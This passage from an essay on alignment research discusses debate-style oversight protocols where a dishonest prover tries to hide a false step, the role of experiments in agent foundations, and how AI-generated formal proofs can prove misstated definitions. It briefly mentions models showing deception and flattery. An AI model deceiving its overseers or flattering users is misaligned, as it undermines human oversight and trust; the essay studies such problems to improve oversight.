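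The same three researchers published another protocol in 2025. A *prover* breaks its claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives each a probability. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low. For the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give each step a probability of 99.9%. If the steps are independent, the conclusion has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the estimator hasn't had to find the false step. The prover can't locate the false step either, so it can't pick out an estimate that is badly wrong.

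An honest prover with a sound chain of 1,000 steps would have the same trouble, because lowering each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point would make a certain conclusion unlikely. The protocol therefore assumes *stability*, meaning that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion hardly changes when the estimates change slightly. It isn't clear how many important questions have arguments like that.

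Christiano helped find the first serious fault in debate, his own proposal, within about two years, and no deployed system had to fail first. Both revisions kept the central idea that a judge can settle a large dispute by checking a small part of it. But in 2021 Christiano also described a failure story that applied to debate and several related methods. A system might learn something useful about the world through a training process too complicated for it to retrace, and then be unable to break that knowledge into pieces for a debate. The revised protocols don't seem to solve this problem, since both still need an argument that can be broken into smaller claims.

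### Would experiments help?

Human trials helped to expose the problem with debate. Some researchers in *agent foundations*, the attempt to build a general theory of agents, don't expect experiments to help them in the same way. Altair argues that powerful agents don't exist yet and that current models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He thinks researchers already have the facts they need but haven't yet understood them. A commenter on *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* holds that empirical work on a superintelligence is strictly impossible until one exists.

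A critic of Altair replied that researchers can already study two kinds of partial agent, people and current AI models. Both behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and a theory of agency should let us identify which. If it can't explain anything about either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first really powerful models.

One researcher took a sharper position in June 2026, arguing that agency either has a self-contained theory, as computability does, or has no such theory at all. In the first case, the researcher held, experiments would only apply the theory, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of computation. In the second, experimenters should study whatever is left once people stop asking the confused question. A reader objected that a theory meant to solve alignment has to describe today's examples of the problem.

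*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, from the same month, offers a way to make the dispute more specific. People can define computation by what a Turing machine can do, by how many steps a problem needs, by what is feasible in our universe, or by what actual chips do. Each definition depends on more facts about the world than the one before. The post suggests asking how different from ours a universe could be with a given alignment strategy still working there, for example whether the strategy would work in a universe with the same mathematics but different laws of physics.

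The claim that there is no middle position is plausible for a finished theory, but not for one that people are still looking for. Turing didn't run experiments, but he relied on familiar facts about people, such as how many symbols they can take in at a glance. Through experience with practical methods, people found reasons to define "feasible" as polynomial time and learned where that definition misleads. Nobody yet knows whether agency is more like computability or more like a confused question, but experiments on current systems could at least rule out some candidate definitions.

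### When proofs become cheap

Theorists now have another source of criticism. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 open problems, and OpenAI counts 63% of these problems as fully solved. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

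Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it can't tell whether the definitions express what anyone had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, written as the claim that

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose someone restricts the numbers to positive ones but accidentally adds the condition c < a. Then aⁿ alone is greater than cⁿ, so aⁿ + bⁿ can never equal cⁿ, and Lean will accept a short proof of a statement that has almost nothing to do with Fermat's.

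In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Checking what a formal proof states can be a lot of work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a 43-million-line proof classifying these groups, which are the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. To be sure what it proves, a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic* groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

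The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, but this tests for some faults better than others. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a definition left out a group that belongs on the list, the theorem would normally be false and the proof would fail, but if a definition let in extra groups, the theorem would still be true, so the proof could still work.

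### Faster correction, or more to correct

Researchers should find some wrong definitions much sooner now that proofs take less work. For thirteen years people could cite Hutter's theorem that AIXI is Pareto optimal without noticing that every policy is. Today a researcher could ask an AI model to find a policy that *isn't* Pareto optimal, and might learn the same day that there are none. Researchers can ask similar questions about any formal definition, such as whether anything satisfies it, whether everything does, and whether it implies the properties people expect.

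Models are also good at finding counterexamples. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a test in which models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs for 200 randomly chosen conjectures. A new copy of the model then checked these and accepted at least four fifths. Researchers have begun to train models specifically to find counterexamples. In *Learning to Disprove* (2026), a model guesses a counterexample and then writes a formal proof that it works. But as Lakatos's pupils found, someone with a counterexample still has to decide whether to change the conjecture or the definition.

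Models have so far been less successful at repairing definitions. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) had one copy of a language model attack a definition and another repair it, over thousands of rounds and 20 concepts. The definitions became longer but no more accurate, rather like Delta's definition of a polyhedron. Human experts rejected many of the counterexamples, and a model acting as judge accepted about twice as many as the experts did. A proof checker can verify a counterexample in mathematics, but no program can verify one to a definition of a word like "manipulation".

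The opposite worry is that people will build much more on a wrong definition before anyone examines it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic's model wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. People who formalize a proof by hand spend a long time with its definitions, and Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues say in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that part of the pleasure is discovering how to improve them. They fear that a rushed attempt to formalize everything would do lasting damage. One team given AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres found it easier to throw the code away and start again.

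Deciding which correct results matter is a separate skill from producing them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings. If a model gives a theorist a hundred theorems about a definition of power-seeking, she may have to find for herself the one that shows the definition is empty.

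Automated research may also favour the definitions that are easiest to score. Anthropic tested whether AI agents could train faults such as deception and flattery out of other models, and chose this task partly because public benchmarks already measure those faults. It says success is harder to measure on problems like supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. A commenter on *can we safely automate alignment research* argues that people can judge progress in AI capabilities by something as simple as revenue, but have to judge alignment by their own fallible opinions.

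Which effect is larger probably depends on what people ask the models to prove. A researcher who starts by trying to show that a definition is empty, impossible or too wide will find many faults faster than Hutter's readers did, while one who asks only for further consequences will get a larger theory with the same faults. Proofs alone won't show either of them what the formal model leaves out. A modern prover could have quickly confirmed Krawczyk's theorem about TLS and would still have missed the padding attack.
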